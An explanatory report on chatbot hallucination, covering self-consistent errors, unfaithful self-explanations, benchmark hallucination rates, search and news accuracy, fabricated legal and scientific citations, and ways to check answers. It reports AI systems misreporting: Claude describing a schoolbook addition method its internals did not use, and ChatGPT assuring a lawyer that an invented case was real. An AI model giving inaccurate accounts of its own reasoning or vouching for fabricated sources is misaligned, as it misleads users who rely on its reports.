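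Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting errors on four models. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones (guessing scores 0.5). The low scores were expected, because the researchers had selected those errors for their lack of variation. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, including P(True) and small probes trained to recognise errors from the model's hidden states. The probes still scored at least 0.75 when trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the hidden states usually contain some trace of the error.

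Post-training may make the problem worse. In Huang and colleagues' study, the assistants repeated the same false answer in every attempt for 68% of their confident errors, and semantic entropy's score fell from 0.78 with the pretrained models to 0.51 with the assistants. Farquhar and colleagues, however, obtained a score of 0.79 with assistants. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Huang and colleagues sampled answers the models had already given with high confidence, although the newer assistants may also vary their answers less.

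A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined questions for which Llama and Gemma models had the correct knowledge, and found that many of their wrong answers were still highly certain. A strong shortcut association could cause this, since it would favour the same wrong answer on every attempt.

Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues propose, can expose an error that a model repeats each time it answers the original wording. Consulting a different model can also help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues combined the probes with readings from a second model's hidden states, the scores on self-consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93.

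### Explaining an answer after giving it

A model that answers correctly may still be unable to say how it reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it replied "95". When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The features that produced the answer worked differently. Some estimated the sum at about 92. Others, working in parallel, processed only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The map of features contained no step for carrying a 1.

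Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made the right number more probable. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the calculation.

The explanation is still useful as a correct way to do the sum, but it is misleading as a report of what the network did. The same caution applies when a chatbot explains why it chose a diagnosis or recommended a product, because its training text would lead it to write a sensible justification whether or not that was how it reached its answer. This is only one example, though, and the model gave its answer before any working. If it had written out the sum first, the digits it wrote would have influenced the result.

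### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A model can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. GPT-4o correctly stated that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this failure after Potemkin villages, the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

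Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake when writing haikus. Because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but gets some other example of the concept wrong. Passing an exam designed for people would then be weak evidence that the model understands the concept.

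They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had done so, they still wrongly classified about 27% of examples, and failed at 40% of requests to write an example and 40% of requests to edit one. (The paper gives 55% for classification, because it doubles that figure so that guessing would score 100%.)

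GPT-4o failed to produce a valid example for seven of nine game theory concepts but only two of eleven psychology concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in psychology.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. They had each model write an example or a counterexample, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in less than 2%.

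*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study never gave people the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding in people either. For example, physics students who had been taught Archimedes' principle have struggled to say what happens to a pool's water level when someone moves an anvil from a canoe into the water. The post also objects that doubling the scores makes the models look worse. This is a fair criticism of the classification scores, but the post also halves the writing and editing scores, which the paper had not doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were. Even with these lower figures, the post's author doubts that people would fail so often.

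The tasks may also have tested more than the concepts. Some requests for examples added conditions, such as a game in which every payoff had to be different, and a model could fail by losing track of the numbers. Syllables and rhymes are difficult for a network that receives words as tokens. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better. All the models in the study are now old, and o3-mini's low rate of contradiction suggests that reasoning models may do better, at least on that measure.

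### Does a model understand what it writes?

Some critics think we should expect such failures from a system trained on text. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes one islander's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

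Hicks, Humphries and Slater reach a similar view by considering the purpose of the text. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

The main evidence on the other side is that networks build internal structure they can use for more than one purpose. The feature Claude used to add 6 and 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped predict the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

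They also described to the model a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain below her right ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description didn't mention preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. So the answer depended on an intermediate diagnosis, much as "Austin" depended on Texas.

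Those examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only learns which words tend to follow which. They don't refute Bender and Koller, though, because a network could accurately represent how symptoms relate to diseases without connecting either to a patient. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on how we define the word.

If models had only learned surface patterns, they should fail whenever a problem departs from familiar text, yet newer models have become much better at combining facts in unlikely ways. But GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme, broke it and then noticed the mistake, which it should not have done if models understood concepts as people do. The evidence better fits a third view, that models have learned usable structure in some places and not in others. If so, we can't infer much from a good definition about whether a model can apply the concept, or from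 a good explanation about how it reached its answer.

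## How often current chatbots are wrong, with and without search

In May 2026, the company Forum AI published an audit of how four leading chatbots handle the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources.

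A chatbot's hallucination rate depends on the questions, on whether declining to answer counts as a failure, and on whether the chatbot can search the web. Even the wording of a question can change the rate, as Jung and Gonen found with made-up terms.

### Three scores from one test

AA-Omniscience is a test of what models can recall from their weights. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The company, which compares AI models, reports three scores:

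accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. If a model answers 62% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%, that rate applies only to the other 38%. The model therefore gives wrong answers to 19% of all questions, not half.

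Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is about 12/21, or 57%.

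Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is only 4%, so at most about 4% of all its answers were wrong. But its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the list, and with so few wrong answers to subtract, it can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Argon but made up far more answers.

A model with little factual knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models, one cautious and one small. The last column excludes questions that the model declined or answered only partly.

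| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 13% |
| Cautious model (invented) | 60% | 1.6% | 4% | 58 | 3% |
| Small model (invented) | 5% | 7.6% | 8% | −3 | 60% |

The small model has a low hallucination rate because it declines nearly every question, but most of the answers it does give are wrong. The last column, which isn't one of the three headline scores, is probably the most useful to someone reading an answer.

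The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, that penalty suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model's confidence is above 50%. For a user who wants at least 75% confidence, the penalty would be three points, which would give Fable 5.2 a score of 43 and the cautious model 55. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if told about the heavier penalty, but the example shows that which model is "most reliable" depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

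Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the progress since launch. The company keeps 90% of the original questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so publishing the other 10% doesn't seem to have raised scores much.

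### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can answer hard questions about law are also dependable on easy ones, using 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four that differ in small ways, such as names or layout. The models had no search or other tools.

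The researchers asked each question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four versions four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
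| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they were right on all 16 tries only 86% of the time on average. Small differences between models also grow when all 16 tries must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on all 16.

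If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Four tries at a question therefore raise its chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%, while they raise Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 69% to 84%. Asking again will expose many of the weaker model's errors but almost none of the stronger one's, much as Tan and colleagues found with errors that models repeat.

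About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, as when a key condition of a well-known riddle had been changed. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on all 16 tries fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision.

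The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers, who did not have to be right 16 times in a row, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. That figure is slightly high because the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of four volunteers had solved.

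### What search changes

Neither test allows web search, which many chatbots now use for factual questions. The model writes a search query, and software runs it and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's context. The model then writes its answer, usually with links.

With search, a chatbot mostly reads facts instead of recalling them, so it makes little difference how often or in which order a fact appeared in the training text. Hu and colleagues saw this benefit when they put scientists' profiles in the prompt.

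News is a good test of search because a model's weights can't contain events that happened after training. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 test in which researchers asked six commercial chatbots about the same day's BBC news. The best systems answered about 94% to 96% of the questions correctly, but the average in Hindi was 79.3%.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly without help but improved when researchers put curated evidence in the context. Nobody curates the evidence in an ordinary search, so the model depends on whatever the search returns.

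### Where search breaks down

Search reduces a model's need for knowledge in its weights but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and read the wrong pages.

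The pages that chatbots find through search may be wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as the chatbots gained live search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the share of responses repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35% over the same year.

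If the remaining responses all avoided the false claim, the share of right answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Chatbots seem to have started answering the questions they previously declined, getting about as many right as wrong. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi suggests that some of the wrong answers came from pages that disinformation networks, including Russian ones, had planted for chatbots to find.

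A more recent test was more encouraging. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots also rejected most of the other false claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test differs too much from NewsGuard's earlier ones to measure a trend, but it suggests that chatbots can partly overcome the problem of poor sources.

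A model can also find a good page and misreport it, which is called a faithfulness hallucination. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which grew out of work by public broadcasters, lists several forms of it. A chatbot may put events in the wrong order, claim that one event caused another when it only came first, or apply a statement about a few cases to many. It may also present an old page as current, so a page that was accurate last year can lead to a false answer today, even though the link goes to a reputable site.

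A link in a chatbot's answer shows that a page exists, but the reader has to open it to see whether it supports the sentence next to it. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, collected 300 responses from three chatbots during the 2024 British election campaign and found that some links did not relate directly to the claim. One likely reason is that each word of an answer depends on the model's weights as well as the retrieved text, so a detail recalled from training can end up in a sentence with a link to a page that doesn't mention it.

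In its 2026 audit, Forum AI found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). This doesn't show that the citations caused the errors, because an answer with many sources is probably longer and makes more claims that could be wrong.

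### Why news studies disagree

Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that the newest broadcasters' study, by the BBC and other European outlets in 2025, found problems in about 45% of chatbot answers based on news articles. This seems hard to reconcile with the 94% to 96% accuracy of the best systems in the Stanford test.

The results differ partly because the broadcasters tested older systems, and probably also because they used a different standard. In an earlier BBC study, 45 journalists judged answers to 100 news questions on seven points, including impartiality, context and whether the answer separated fact from opinion. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Editors have good reason to care about missing context, but an answer could fail that test without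 containing a false statement, so the 45% and 51% figures are not hallucination rates.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts, which covered everyday consumer questions as well as politics and foreign affairs. About 30% of the responses contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure for elections also includes answers with a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The 30% figure counts whole responses, so a long response with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

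### Answers that change from day to day

In an initial trial, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, ChatGPT matched footage to the wrong event and invented a source and date for it. Some chatbots answered correctly when asked again a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own article on the subject. Search could help only after somebody had checked the claim and published the result, so chatbots are likely to be least reliable about new rumours.

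Full Fact chose those claims because they were misleading, and 39 is a count of errors rather than a rate. Its larger benchmark is a better guide to ordinary questions. The charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026. For this report, staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which covers balance and avoiding misinformation.

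Many answers were accurate, and none of the models repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old rules or figures as current. Several gave a single answer where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, which misjoins a real rule with a place where it doesn't apply.

In a few cases, the answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Asking the same question every day exposes these failures, while a single test would show either a success or an error depending on the day. The cause is still hard to identify, because the model may have picked different words by chance, the search may have returned different pages, or the developer may have changed the system between tests.

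The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, also compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government text. It found that quality varied widely, with a "long tail" of poor answers, and that the chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know something, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. A good average is little help to someone who gets a poor answer, especially if it looks like the others.

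Voting rules raise the same difficulties, since they vary by place and change between elections. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, consultants at the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit organisation. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report, states that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

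The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Claude's poor result is compatible with a Claude model leading AA-Omniscience, because that test rewards knowledge stored in the weights, which is little help with a deadline that changes from one election to the next. The chatbot people use may also run a different Claude model from the one that leads the ranking, and a chatbot doesn't necessarily search before every answer.

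### What a 57% failure rate counted

In September 2026, news reports said that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The claim comes from "Artificial Authority", a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers and so has a commercial interest in the result. Saturn tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, asking each model every question five times (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). Across the 17 models still in use, 57% of the answers failed.

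An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This standard is hard for a long answer to meet. If a question requires ten items and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 43% of the time.

More than half of the failures were omissions. Saturn classed 18.4% of failures as leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% as incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1% and outdated guidance 2.3%. Since 57% of all answers failed, about 3.5% of all answers failed because of an invented rule and 1.3% because of outdated guidance. The remaining 36% of failures fell into other categories, which may include other false statements, such as wrong calculations. Even if all of these failures involved false statements, only about 25% of all answers would have failed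 for that reason, although some incomplete answers could also have contained errors that Saturn's categories don't show.

Omissions still matter, because a saver who never hears about a deadline can lose as much money as one who hears the wrong date. They were also a greater risk on harder questions. On questions that combined several tax rules and precise figures, 88% of answers failed, compared with 46% on general questions that needed no calculation. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, passed 61% of the time overall but only 33% on the hard questions.

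## How people rely on chatbot answers, and which answers to check

If someone tells you the exact title, university and year of a dissertation, you normally assume that they have seen it or looked it up. People who don't know such things tend to hesitate or stay vague, and those who make up details risk their reputations. Fluency and detail are therefore reasonable evidence that a person knows the subject, but they are much weaker evidence in a chatbot, because it produces a false title by the same steps as a true one, and just as fluently.

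Readers should be more careful with a detailed answer, even though it sounds better researched, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. For example, "Kalai wrote a dissertation about machine learning" is less likely to be wrong than a claim that also gives the title, the year and the university.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people judge more familiar sources, such as by reputation, and argues that chatbots present a new problem. A newspaper that reports one local election accurately will probably report the next one accurately, because the same people work on both. But a chatbot may be right about Marie Curie and then, in the next sentence, invent a birthday for a lesser-known chemist with no change of tone.

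### Doubting, checking and acting

O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey reviewed the research and complain that studies often confuse skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (consulting another source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision), according to the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026). A person can doubt an answer and still act on it for lack of time, or check it out of habit without doubting it. A warning that makes people more doubtful may therefore not change what they do.

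McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that varied the chatbot's style and whether people could check its answers. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when the claim was absurd.

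Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The rest had no button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone didn't lower it.

People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so a simple comparison probably overstates the effect of the optional button. The chatbot's information was also always false, so someone who distrusted everything would have done well, and the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues also found that a warning did little. They told some of 508 people that a chatbot's training data was uncertain, but this had no significant effect on how much people trusted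 its information about nanoparticles in sunscreen.

Friendliness seems to be a particular problem. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warmer. *Oxford study links friendly chatbots to higher error rates* (Çıtak, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 400,000 replies from five language models, in which friendlier chatbots made more errors. If both findings hold for commercial products, a friendlier chatbot is wrong more often and its users are less likely to notice.

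Whether people trust a chatbot more than a human depends on who the human is. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and University College London found that users rated AI answers as more credible than identical answers from humans. But in a second experiment by Greussing and colleagues, with 1,059 participants, people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot. These results are compatible because a scientist answering a science question is a more demanding comparison than an unspecified human.

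Yazan and colleagues also found that the decision to check an answer depends largely on the user, with some people always checking and others never checking. This is an inefficient way to catch errors, because people who always check waste time on answers that are almost certainly right, while people who never check accept errors like the invented birthday. It would be better to decide based on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

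### Invented cases in court

The harm from unchecked answers is best documented in the courts, where opponents look for mistakes and judges record their findings. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court in New York to dismiss the case. One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and his side's brief then cited several decisions that did not exist.

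Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find these decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeals courts have since repeated to other lawyers.

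Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases, which contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The cases come from dozens of countries, though coverage is best for the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, but Nadia Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

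The numbers now appear to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, the fourth quarter had only 117, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet, however. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues punished, and it isn't possible to tell from the count how much each factor contributed.

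Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also can't give an error rate, because it covers legal decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated material and so leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Charlotin does not claim to track every fake citation, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, looked for a wider effect in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in citations to cases that don't exist. One reason they give is that people are bad at citation too. A few thousand invented cases would be hard to see among the wrong page numbers and misspelled names in millions of documents. An invented case still harms the client whose lawyer files it.

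Lookups would also miss a subtler error, a misjoined fact in which a real case is cited for a point it does not support. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and invented legal claims. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

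In another failed correction, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief with more of them, according to Masnick in *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt. Penalties have grown since *Mata*. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings, barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

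### Invented references in research

Scientific references are easier to study than legal ones, because researchers can ask a model for a set of them and look up each one. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested GPT-4o this way in June 2025. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024 and has since replaced it. The researchers asked for six literature reviews, two each on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Each was to be about 2,000 words long with at least 20 citations. They chose these disorders because researchers have written a great deal about depression and much less about body dysmorphic disorder.

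| Subject | Citations | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 68 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

Overall, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 citations (20%), and another 64 contained errors. Together these make up 56% of the citations, though the paper's abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds". Linardon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 invented 18% of its references and GPT-3.5 invented 55%.

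The pattern fits the finding that models are worse at recalling material that appears less often in their training text. It is less clear that narrow questions are riskier than broad ones. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references in a review of digital treatments and 17% of those in a general review, but the other two disorders showed no significant difference. GPT-4o also wrote only one review of each type for each disorder, so a single bad one could change the figures a lot.

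The invented references could pass a quick inspection. Thirty-three of them had a DOI, the permanent code that links to a publication, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated papers. Someone who clicked one and saw a journal page load might not have checked further.

A larger test suggests that users can avoid most invented citations by not asking chatbots for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. In 3,030 replies where nobody had asked for references, the models gave no formal citations, so every invented one followed a request. A user who needs sources may therefore do better to take the claims from the chatbot and search a library database for the literature.

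Some of these references have reached published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four large collections for citations that match no known publication. Typing errors and gaps in databases produced such citations long before chatbots existed, so the study measures how far the rate has risen above its earlier level. This is a sound way to estimate how many references chatbots invented, but it cannot show which ones. Consultants make the same mistake as academics. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a publication by the consulting firm KPMG that contained many hallucinations.

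### Which answers to check, and how

Names, dates, numbers and references most need checking, especially when the subject is obscure. The model's training text may have mentioned them only once or never, and the model can easily generate a plausible substitute. Thousands of passages in that text explain how vaccines work, but there may be none that give the year a minor chemist changed universities. A subject's fame is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right, though. GPT-4o made mistakes in about a third of its references on depression, and with well-known subjects, strong associations may displace the right answer.

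The most effective remedy is to paste the relevant document into the conversation, so that the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. This nearly eliminated errors in the test on pairs of scientists, but that test only required the model to find one fact, and summarising is harder. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports a study of almost 5,000 summaries by ten models that are now old. The models were given the original abstracts or articles, but still drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. It is safer to ask for the passage that supports each claim and then find that passage in the document.

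When a question combines several facts, asking for the intermediate facts before the answer makes them easier for the model to combine and gives the reader short claims to look up one at a time. Asking for them afterwards is less useful, because the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. An early error carries through to the end, so the steps are useful mainly if someone checks them.

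Asking the question in reverse is a quick test for facts that link two specific things. If a chatbot's answer is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the user can open a new conversation and ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Models seem to store the two directions separately, so an answer invented in one direction is unlikely to reappear in the other. The test is worthless in the same conversation, because the earlier answer is part of the model's input.

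An answer that the reversed question confirms is probably right, but an unconfirmed one may be right too, because the reversal curse can make a chatbot fail the reversed question. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the reversed question confirms 48 of the right answers and one wrong one. Then 48 of the 49 confirmed answers (98%) are right, but so are 32 of the 51 unconfirmed ones. The test also works only when the reversed question has a single answer, and it may confirm a popular myth.

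Asking the question again in a new conversation works on the same principle as semantic entropy. An answer that changes between attempts is probably a guess. The conversation has to be new because a chatbot is more likely to repeat an answer that is already in the conversation. Some chatbots also carry notes between conversations, so switching that feature off may help. Getting the same answer each time is weaker evidence that it is correct, because current models often repeat the same mistake every time.

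Asking another company's model is a better way to check an answer than asking the same model again. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, keeping only references on which three or more models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although careful people may simply be more likely to do so. Models trained on much the same web pages will share some errors, and requiring agreement will presumably exclude many real papers that only one model cites.

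When an answer comes with a link, readers can check it by opening the page, finding the sentence that supports the claim, and then considering the date and who wrote it. A page that loads proves very little, since even invented references can have working codes. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, in February 2025 Google's AI summary presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The citation was real and the page did contain the claim, so a reader had to open it and recognise the joke to catch the error.

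### Why "are you sure?" is weak evidence

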